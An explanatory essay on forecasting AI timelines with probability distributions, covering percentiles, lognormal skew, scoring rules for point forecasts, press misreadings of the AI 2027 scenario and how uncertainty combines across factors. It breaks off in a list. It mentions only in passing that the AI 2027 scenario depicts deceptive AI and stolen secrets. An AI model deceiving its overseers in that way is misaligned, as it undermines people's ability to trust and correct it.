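# Forecasting AI timelines and other multi-factor futures with distributions instead of single predictions

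## Timelines, point predictions and probability distributions

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability or have a particular effect on the world. People use them to decide what to research, what to regulate and which careers to train for.

Such a forecast can name a single year, as in "AI will match top human experts in 2030". It can also spread probability over many years, for example by giving an even chance by 2030, with 2027 as an early date, some year after 2050 as a late one, and a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside that range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held roughly this second view when the philosopher Toby Ord described it in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026. If no such AI exists at the end of 2031, the single-year prediction will have been wrong, but that outcome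 had roughly even odds under the second forecast.

A point prediction is a forecast that names one value. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, which for AI timelines means every possible arrival date, including "never".

### Reading a distribution

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster assigns the following probabilities to when some well-defined kind of AI will arrive. The numbers are invented.

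| Arrival | Probability | Probability per year | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 4% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 2046–2055 | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| After 2055, or never | 10% | – | – |

The "probability per year" column gives the density, which is what most published graphs of AI timelines plot. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. Density corrects for the width of the periods. The row for 2031–2035 holds more probability than the row for 2028 but spreads it over five years, so the graph peaks in 2028 and has fallen a long way by 2033. The peak is the mode, the most likely year, though the forecaster gives 82% to other years.

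The last column gives the cumulative curve. If *T* is the arrival date, the curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), and the density is its slope. A statement such as "40% by the end of 2029" gives one point on this curve, and forecasters often publish only one. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had recently raised his probability of human-level AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That fixes one point on his curve, but the remaining 35% could fall almost entirely in 2029 or be spread over a century.

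Reading the same curve in the other direction, from a probability to a date, gives percentiles. The table's 10th percentile is the end of 2027, and its 90th is the end of 2055. The 80% interval runs between these dates, and the forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before it and 10% to arrival after it. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2030. The right tail is the probability of outcomes much later than the median, such as the 30% that this forecaster places after 2035.

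The mean, or probability-weighted average, is sensitive to how far out a tail like this one lies. If the last 10% of the probability all falls in 2080, the mean arrival date is late 2037. Moving that 10% to 2150 shifts the mean to late 2044, although the forecaster's view of the next thirty years hasn't changed. If any of that 10% stands for "never", there is no finite mean. The median stays at the end of 2030 in each case, which is a good reason for forecasters to report medians.

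### What the dates refer to

A probability distribution over dates has to refer to a specific event, and people who discuss timelines have several in mind, which could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists some of them: the first system with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction.

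The most common label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can, but it has no agreed threshold. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the foot of the mountain can sensibly plan for walking through the cloud, but on the way up they cannot say at which step they entered it. It is already unclear whether AI has reached AGI. In February 2026, *Nature* published a piece arguing that existing frontier systems should count as AGI.

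Ord prefers the term "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects. He means AI that changes civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or by making half of all people permanently unemployable. Other authors use different thresholds. In her 2020 report on the computing power needed for transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

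The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term "AGI" and defines a series of capability levels, the lowest of which is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point where a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a stricter test. In a present-day company that has dismissed all its human coders, the AI must keep the project moving as fast as those coders would have without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

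AI research involves writing code, but also choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of this and so can fully automate AI research and development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

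Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once. Superintelligence (ASI), the highest level, is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Much better" means that the gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

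Transformative AI does not correspond to a fixed level on this capability scale. AI less capable than TED-AI might transform the economy, or the economy might take years to change after TED-AI exists.

Take-off is the period from the automation of all or much of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. On the ladder, it runs from AC or SAR to ASI. Its length is uncertain separately from its start date, so two people who agree on when the Automated Coder will arrive can still disagree by a decade on when superintelligence will.

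It is therefore easy to think forecasters disagree when they are predicting different things. Ord illustrates the debate between short and long timelines with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The two men do disagree, but part of the gap arises because Amodei gave his most likely dates for a capability, while Erdil gave his median for an economic outcome.

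Some predictions don't define the event they forecast. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, argues that nobody will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027" in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, because it comes without a definition. He contrasts it with a question from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its expert panel when AI would beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median answer was 2050.

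Which of two forecasts is earlier can even depend on the milestone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped build the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and then adjusted its output using his own judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026 his median for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the modelled take-off was too slow.

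Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The difference between the two events seems unlikely to explain the 69-year gap, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. Both answers are points on the same cumulative curve, and a respondent with a settled distribution would give consistent answers, so many respondents evidently did not have one.

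Finally, forecasts differ in what they assume. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The project admitted that it had previously been unclear about this and that its authors had been making different assumptions. Anyone who expects governments to slow progress should forecast later dates than the project does, even if they agree with all its technical judgements.

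### One bet, and a bet at odds

Treating the future as one bet means acting or arguing as if one outcome were certain. Mowshowitz warns against this in either direction. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it expects the decisive events in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Ord similarly worries that people who work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and started betting on it.

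People and governments often have to choose a single course of action, even when their forecasts cover many outcomes. A person has only one career, and a government has to either pass a law or not. They can still consider several outcomes when they choose, and they may well pick something that is ideal for none of them.

A bet at stated odds is also different, because evaluating it requires a probability. The forecaster in the table gives a 40% chance to arrival by the end of 2029, so she expects to break even if she risks $40 to win $60 (0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0). She should take the bet if the prize is larger and prefer the other side if it is smaller. Someone certain of arrival by then would accept any odds. A person can therefore bet on early AI while thinking it unlikely, without contradiction, if the odds are long enough.

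The 40% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects the event given what she knows. It can be expressed as the odds at which she would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet. She can't look back over many similar cases, as a weather forecaster can when giving a 40% chance of rain, because the first TED-AI will arrive only once, if at all. One outcome can rarely prove her wrong. If the AI in the table arrives in 2041, the fact that she gave that year only about 1.5% wouldn't show that her forecast was bad, because any single year that far out would have had a small probability.

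A forecaster's probabilities can be checked only against her record over many forecasts. She is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. For AI, this check has to use nearer and smaller questions, such as benchmark scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This evidence is useful but weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because misses in the same direction probably share a cause. Errors about the next year of benchmark scores also may not carry over to forecasts of when TED-AI will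 arrive.

### Ord's thesis

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, mainly because well-informed experts continue to disagree. He concludes that plans should allow for both early and late arrival. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

A "broad" distribution has a wide spread, whether its median is early or late. Ord counts Kokotajlo's distribution as broad, even though Kokotajlo was a leading figure in the short-timelines camp and his median was eight years earlier than Ord's (for a different milestone). A broad distribution still expresses a view. Ord allows that "no idea when it will happen" understates what such a distribution contains, but he thinks it summarizes Kokotajlo's better than "4 years" would. He is less consistent about whom the thesis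 covers. He addresses it to "most of us", which leaves room for people with unusually good evidence, but elsewhere he writes that everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape.

Some of the forecasters he relied on have since changed their forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even the highest figure in that range leaves a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts changed in the right direction but puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than such forecasts assume.

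## What a single predicted year leaves out

An arrival date can't be in the past but could be any distance in the future. For this reason, most of the AI timelines that Ord collected in Forethought's essay peak early and then decline slowly over decades. The mode, median and mean of such a distribution can be years apart, and a forecaster could honestly give any of them when asked for "the" date.

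### Why the mode, median and mean separate

The lognormal distribution is a standard way to describe a waiting time with a long right tail. A forecaster who uses it thinks in factors instead of years, so the wait is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. The logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the logarithm of the median *m*, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the forecaster's uncertainty.

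Take a median of 4 years and σ = 1. Then:

- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 4 × 0.368 ≈ 1.5 years
- median = *m* = 4 years
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 4 × 1.649 ≈ 6.6 years

The 80% interval runs from 1.1 to 14.4 years. The chance of arrival is 16% by the mode and 69% by the mean.

The mode comes early because the same probability is spread over fewer years there. This forecaster gives 26% to a wait of two to four years and another 26% to a wait of four to eight, which averages 13% per year in the first period and about 6% in the second. The mean comes late because long waits raise the average by more than short waits lower it. A wait of eight years is four years longer than the median, but a wait of two years is only two years shorter.

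Greater uncertainty widens these gaps even if the median stays where it is:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | 80% interval | Arrival by the mode | Arrival in 3 to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 years | 4 years | 4.5 years | 2.1–7.6 years | 31% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 4 years | 6.6 years | 1.1–14.4 years | 16% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 years | 4 years | 12.3 years | 0.6–27.3 years | 7% | 14% |

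Someone who hears only "four years" cannot tell which row of the table the forecaster has in mind. Ord thinks almost everyone would take it to mean three to five years, but all three forecasters in the table give that range less than a 50% chance.

### How the best single number depends on the penalty for error

If a forecaster has to give one number, the best choice depends on how errors are penalised. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which summary of the forecaster's probability distribution minimises the expected penalty under each common scoring rule.

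Squared error penalizes a four-year miss sixteen times as much as a one-year miss. The expected penalty for a guess *x* is the variance of the distribution plus (mean − *x*)², so the forecaster minimizes it by giving the mean.

Absolute error counts every year of a miss equally, and the median minimizes it on average. Moving the guess one day later reduces the error by a day if the event comes after the guess and adds a day if it comes before. The move therefore lowers the average error until the guess reaches the median, where the event is as likely to come earlier as later. In the example with σ = 1, guessing the median of four years gives an average miss of 4.5 years, which is longer than the predicted wait. The average miss is 5.1 years for the mean and 5.3 for the mode.

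Under an all-or-nothing penalty, which treats every miss alike, the best guess depends on how close counts as a hit. Gneiting points out that the usual claim that the mode is best is therefore only approximately true. If the guess has to be within six months, the best choice is the middle of the one-year window with the highest probability. In the example, that is about 1.6 years from now, with a 16% chance of success. If the guess can be off by up to two years, the best choice moves to 2.5 years and the chance of success rises to 53%. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the best guess approaches the mode.

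Being wrong in one direction can also be worse than being wrong in the other. Suppose AI arriving before the planned date is four times as bad, per year of error, as AI arriving after it. The best date to plan for is then the 20th percentile, which is 1.7 years from now in the example. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore name 1.7 and 6.6 years and both be right for their own problem.

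Gneiting ran a simulation to show what happens when forecasters don't know in advance how their errors will be penalized. Three imaginary forecasters predicted a volatile asset's value on each of 100,000 days. A statistician who knew the process behind the values forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won on relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the statistician's means were far from the median because the values had a long right tail, with a median less than half the mean. When she knew the penalty in advance and forecast the median instead, her absolute error fell to 0.86, below the pessimist's 0.96.

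Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point forecast should either say beforehand how errors will be penalized or ask for a particular summary, such as the median. Most people who ask "when will we get AGI?" do neither. A single predicted year is then ambiguous, even if the forecaster has a precise distribution in mind and both sides agree on what AGI means.

We can sometimes work out afterwards which summary a forecaster was using. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) presents a method for inferring it from a long series of forecasts and outcomes, and applies the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of rain. The first transformative AI will provide only one outcome, so asking the forecaster is the only practical way to find out what they meant by "2030".

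### What professional forecasters report

Economists have data on how much this matters. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economic forecasters in the United States for point predictions of growth and inflation, and for the probabilities they give to different ranges of each. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) uses both sets of answers to check whether the forecasters' point predictions matched their own distributions.

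Most of the single predictions were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution, whether mean, median or mode. The exceptions tended to make the economy look better than the forecaster's own probabilities implied.

This is fairly reassuring about point predictions in economics, but I would be an error to carry the reassurance over to AI timelines.

The distribution for next year's growth is probably close to symmetric, so its mean, median and mode nearly coincide, and a forecaster who gives any of them will look consistent. AI timeline distributions have long tails, so forecasters could report their beliefs just as faithfully and name years far apart, depending on which of the three they gave. The survey's probabilities are also for ranges, so they show the centre of a forecaster's distribution only approximately.

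Ord suggests that much of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Enthusiasts and people worried about extinction both talk about the next few years, because such an early arrival would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative commentators say that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord points out that both claims are true of his own distribution.

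### Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026

Kokotajlo publishes his full distribution, which makes it possible to see what any one number would omit. As Ord read it in March 2026, the distribution for TED-AI, with its median of 2030 and its 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050, peaked in 2028 and gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. (The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, most recently before the autumn in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

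Kokotajlo's median was four years away, as in the lognormal example with σ = 1, and the early end of the interval was about one year away in both. The late end of his interval was more than 24 years away, compared with 14 in the example, so his right tail was even longer. A commenter on Forethought's essay noted that his 80% interval for superintelligence was far wider, from 2027 to 2195.

Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term:

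| Presidential term | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The most likely year is 2028, in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, from 2029 to 2032. Each year of that term is less likely than 2028, but the four together hold more probability than the whole period up to the end of 2028. The mode therefore depends on whether the forecaster counts in years or in terms, which is a good reason not to build a plan around it. By Kokotajlo's numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

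### How the press read *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how a year near the mode can turn into a confident prediction in public. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025. Co-author Scott Alexander disclosed the change in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, but he recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

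People who knew the scenario only from the news saw little of this. The Star in Malaysia ran a New York Times column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The column opened with "The year is 2027" and described stolen secrets and deceptive AI in the present tense before explaining that these were scenarios. VentureBeat's headline, *2027 AGI forecast maps a 24-month sprint to human-level AI*, presented the year itself as the forecast.

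The confusion grew when the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates. In January 2026 the project listed the errors it had found in the coverage. It said the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the forecasters had been confident a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027. It also said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a date produced by running the new model with every input at its median. That date is not a mode, and it is not necessarily the median of the model's forecasts. The same four papers also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs.

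Comparing median with median, or mode with mode, gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. His mode, or most likely year, went from 2027 to 2028, although the first figure was for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the second was for TED-AI. The newspapers were right that his forecast had lengthened, but comparing the old mode with the new median exaggerates the delay, making it about three and a half years.

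The authors were partly to blame. They stated their uncertainty several times in the scenario, but acknowledged that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes very prominently, which made it hard for journalists to find the correct comparison. They also put the year in the title. After the articles appeared, they added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and switched the website to Kokotajlo's inputs.

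In the discussion of Ord's essay, one reader found it "a bit disingenuous" to choose the most likely year when the medians were later. A co-author replied that the mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The lognormal example only just meets this condition, with its mode at the 16th percentile. Another commenter compared the choice to estimating a project. Someone might expect a job to take six months but describe only four months of steps, because the other two allow for delays that are hard to list individually. This seems a reasonable defence of the scenario's pace, but it doesn't help a reader who mistakes the four months for the estimate.

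Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, he thinks many will dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone concerned about AI risk, even though the authors considered that outcome likely when they published.

### Turning a named date into a probability

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but did not say how likely this was. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's prediction precise in autumn 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

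He first specified that such systems would have to automate AI research almost completely, along with most remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed that the prediction would be clearly false if AI seemed capable of none of these by the start of July 2027. "We expect" suggested a probability of more than 50%, but other statements by Anthropic and its chief executive used words such as "could", which might mean only 25%. He interpreted the company's view as a probability of about 50%. His own estimate was around 6%, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than existing trends indicated.

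Probabilities support conclusions about the two views that "early 2027" alone does not. Greenblatt noted that anyone who gives 50% to early 2027 must also give a substantial probability, presumably over 25%, to arrival before October 2026. The probabilities also determine how strongly the result should count as evidence for either view. The probability of a miss is 50% on Anthropic's presumed view and 94% on Greenblatt's, so a miss would favour his view by a factor of only about two, while a hit would favour Anthropic's by a factor of about eight. Greenblatt accordingly warned against concluding too much from a miss alone, though he wanted those who had made the prediction to admit a miss if it happened. He also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

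### Stating a forecast briefly

People still use single numbers because they are easy to remember and repeat accurately, and because they fit in a headline. They can also make a forecast easier to check. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) singled out *AI 2027* for its extreme concreteness, which made it easy to test in retrospect but harder to get right. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

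Testability is a weaker argument for giving a single date than for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* describes many intermediate events that readers can check as they happen. But its title gives a year without a probability, so a wrong year would refute only someone who was certain of it. A full distribution is easier to grade fairly, but few people want one in conversation. A reader of Ord's essay said that explaining a distribution to most of his friends would take an hour, while "between 2030 and 2040" struck them as uselessly vague. Ord said he didn't know the best solution, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

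Giving two percentiles is a good compromise. Another commenter on the essay put the full automation of AI research at "maybe 25%" within two and a half years and 50% within five. This is nearly as short as a single date, but it gives both the median of the forecast and a sense of its uncertainty. If the distribution is lognormal, those two numbers determine the rest of it, and they imply a one-in-ten chance that full automation takes more than about 19 years.

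But that last figure depends on the assumed shape, and a third percentile can show that the shape is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates how long AI will take to advance from handling 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outthinking the greatest human experts in nine fields out of ten. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than four, and 75% that it takes less than ten. A lognormal curve through the first two points would put the third at sixteen years.

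Which percentiles to give depends on the audience. Some commenters on Ord's essay favoured the 25th, 50th and 75th, but the reader with the napkin thought a third number would confuse over 90% of people, and he leaned towards giving only the 25th and 75th. The range between those two leaves out half the probability, which a listener could easily forget. For a forecast with a long tail, it seems better to include a late percentile and say that the event could fall outside the range. In that form, Kokotajlo's early-2026 view is that AI that matches top experts at virtually everything has an even chance of arriving by 2030, but at least one chance in ten of arriving after 2050.

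## How uncertainty in several factors combines

The AI Futures Project calculated the date on its website by putting a best guess for each part into a formula. This method gives the best guess for the whole only in special cases, and it doesn't show how wide the resulting distribution should be.

### Products

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the effective computing power behind AI in 2030. She multiplies four numbers: spending on chips, chips per dollar, computation per chip and the gain from better algorithms. She knows each to within a factor of 3, meaning her 80% interval runs from a third of her median to three times it. Each number has a lognormal distribution, and the four are independent, so learning one wouldn't change her estimates of the others.

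Multiplying the four low ends gives 1/81 of her central estimate, and multiplying the four high ends gives 81 times that estimate. This range is too wide, because the true value would reach either end only if all four guesses were badly wrong in the same direction. Usually some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

Logarithms show by how much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent quantities add up. Four equal variances give four times the variance, and therefore twice the standard deviation. The uncertainty in the product is then a factor of

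3^√4 = 3² = 9

The 80% interval for the product runs from a ninth of the central estimate to nine times it. If the forecaster kept the original factor of 3, her range would hold only 48% of the probability. A range from 1/81 of the central estimate to 81 times it would hold 99%.

When factors are independent and lognormal, the median of their product equals the product of their medians, so her central estimate is sound. Although each factor's mean is 1.4 times its median, the product's mean is 4.3 times its median. Two people who agree about every factor could therefore publish figures that differ more than fourfold if one reports the mean and the other the median.

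The least certain factor usually accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result. If a forecaster knows three factors to within a factor of 3 but the fourth only to within a factor of 100, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 146. Learning the first three exactly would reduce this only to 100, while narrowing the fourth to within a factor of 3 would reduce it to 9.

### Curved relations

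Many forecasts divide a distance by a speed. Suppose AI is 6 units of progress short of some milestone and will advance by 1, 2 or 3 units a year, with equal probability. At the average speed of 2 units a year, the wait is 3 years. But the three speeds give waits of 6, 3 and 2 years, which average 3.7 years. The average is longer than 3 years because slow progress adds three years to the middle case, while fast progress removes only one.

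This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the graph of a function *g* curves upwards, then

E[*g*(*X*)] ≥ *g*(E[*X*])

where E means the average over the possible values of *X*. Here *X* is the speed and *g*(*X*) is the wait, 6/*X*, so uncertainty about the speed lengthens the average wait. For a function that curves downwards, the inequality is reversed. The median wait is still 3 years, because a higher speed always means a shorter wait and the middle speed therefore gives the middle wait.

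A small chance of near-stagnation greatly increases the average wait. Suppose the forecaster gives 5% to a speed of 0.1 units a year and divides the other 95% equally between the original three speeds. The average speed falls only from 2 to 1.9, and at that speed the wait would be 3.1 years. But the average wait is 6.5 years because the stagnant case takes 60, while the median wait remains 3 years.

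If the speed could be anything from 0 to 4 units a year, with all values equally likely, the median wait would again be 3 years. But the forecaster would have to give a 10% chance to a wait of more than 15 years and a 1% chance to more than 150, and the average wait would be infinite. Her symmetrical beliefs about speed produce a distribution over dates with a long right tail, which is one reason so many AI timelines are skewed.

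When growth compounds, uncertainty about the growth rate increases the average progress by a fixed date but also makes the average arrival date later. Suppose effective computing power will grow either twofold or fourfold a year, with equal probability. Over three years it would grow 8-fold or 64-fold, an average of 36-fold, whereas growth at the average rate of threefold a year would give only 27-fold. Reaching 64-fold growth would take six years or three, an average of 4.5, whereas threefold annual growth would take about 3.8.

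### The latest or earliest of several dates

AI might transform the economy only after developers have built capable systems, regulators have allowed companies to use them and utilities have supplied enough electricity. Suppose each of these conditions has a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2032. If they are independent, the probability that all three are met by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Now suppose there are three possible routes to the milestone, such as three research approaches, and only one needs to succeed. If each again has an independent 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2032, the probability that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

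In general, if *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the cumulative curves of the three parts, the probabilities are:

- all three by *t*: *F*₁(*t*) × *F*₂(*t*) × *F*₃(*t*)
- at least one by *t*: 1 − (1 − *F*₁(*t*)) × (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) × (1 − *F*₃(*t*))

Applying these formulas can move a median by many years. Suppose each of the three waits, measured from the end of 2026, is lognormal with σ = 1 and a median of six years. The median date is then the middle of 2040 for the latest of the three and August 2029 for the earliest. A model that used only the median of each wait would give the end of 2032 in both cases.

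If the three dates always coincide, perhaps because one breakthrough would determine all three, both probabilities are 50%. These probabilities therefore depend as much on whether the dates are independent as on the individual forecasts.

Project planners use the term merge bias for the delay that arises when a task has to wait for several others. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to scheduling, gives the example of a building that needs both an electrical and a plumbing test. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, but the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a heating and air conditioning test with the same odds lowers the chance that all finish on time to 22%.

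The guide also describes a US Coast Guard ship whose schedule had 3,920 activities left in February 2011. A management review two months earlier had identified one risk. The ship's preliminary delivery, which depended on 57 activities, was already five days behind schedule. GAO does not give each activity's chance of being on time, but if each independently had a 99% chance, the chance that all 57 were on time would be 56%. At 95% each, it would be 5%.

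A traditional planning method called PERT misses this effect because it estimates a project's length from a single path through its tasks. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* concludes that PERT underestimates the risk in almost all real schedules, since they have parallel paths. MPUG, a site for project managers, gives the example of two parallel tasks that each take a whole number of days from one to six, with equal probability. Each task takes 3.5 days on average, but finishing both takes about 4.5 days on average.

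Planners can avoid the error with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the results. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* explains that, for a schedule, the computer draws a length for every activity from its distribution and then finds the chain of activities that determines the finish date. That chain can differ from run to run. Forecasters use the same technique in models of AI progress.

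### Shared causes

The factors in an AI forecast are rarely independent. Investment pays for chips, researchers and chip factories, so if it collapses, several kinds of progress will probably slow together. The forecaster's errors then tend to be in the same direction, so they cancel out less.

For the four factors of the computing example, if every pair has the same correlation ρ, measured between their logarithms, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√(4 + 12ρ):

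| Correlation between each pair | Uncertainty in the product |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | factor of 4 |
| 0 | factor of 9 |
| 0.5 | factor of 32 |
| 1 | factor of 81 |

The naive range of 1/81 to 81 is therefore correct if the factors are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, which doesn't seem extreme for quantities that all depend on investment, assuming independence would make the forecaster's interval much too narrow.

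Investment can also narrow the uncertainty in the total. If companies compete for a limited supply of chips, more spending drives up the price, so high spending comes with fewer chips per dollar. For those two factors alone, the uncertainty in the product is a factor of 4.7 if they are independent but only 3 if their correlation is −0.5. Knowing that both factors depend on investment is not enough to determine the sign of the correlation, so the forecaster has to ask how each one changes when investment rises.

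The same question matters for conditions with dates. Suppose there is an even chance that investment stays high. If it does, each of the three conditions in the earlier example has an 80% chance of holding by the end of 2032, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall. But the probability that all three hold is 26%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent, and the probability that at least one holds is 74%, compared with 87.5%. A shared cause makes the conditions more likely to all hold together, but also more likely to all fail together, so having several routes gives less protection.

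A simulation can include such causes directly by drawing the state of investment once in each run and letting it affect everything that depends on it. Schedule analysts do something similar with "risk drivers", causes that can delay several activities. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a simulation of the building schedule for a veterans' hospital complex in Las Vegas. The project executive listed 22 risks, and interviews with 14 experts added 11 more. After merging some and dropping others, the analysts simulated 20, of which 18 were risk drivers.

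### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why humans had seen no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle comes largely from multiplying best guesses.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an average of 100 stars with intelligent life, and the probability that it had none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

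When the authors drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of inhabited stars was still 100, but the median was only about 9, and 82% of draws gave fewer than 100. Jensen's inequality explains why the two probabilities differ so much. If *N* is the expected number of inhabited stars, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−*N*), which curves steeply upwards as *N* approaches zero. Almost all of the 21% comes from draws where several factors happen to be small.

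The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which gives the expected number *N* of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way as a product of seven factors:

- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
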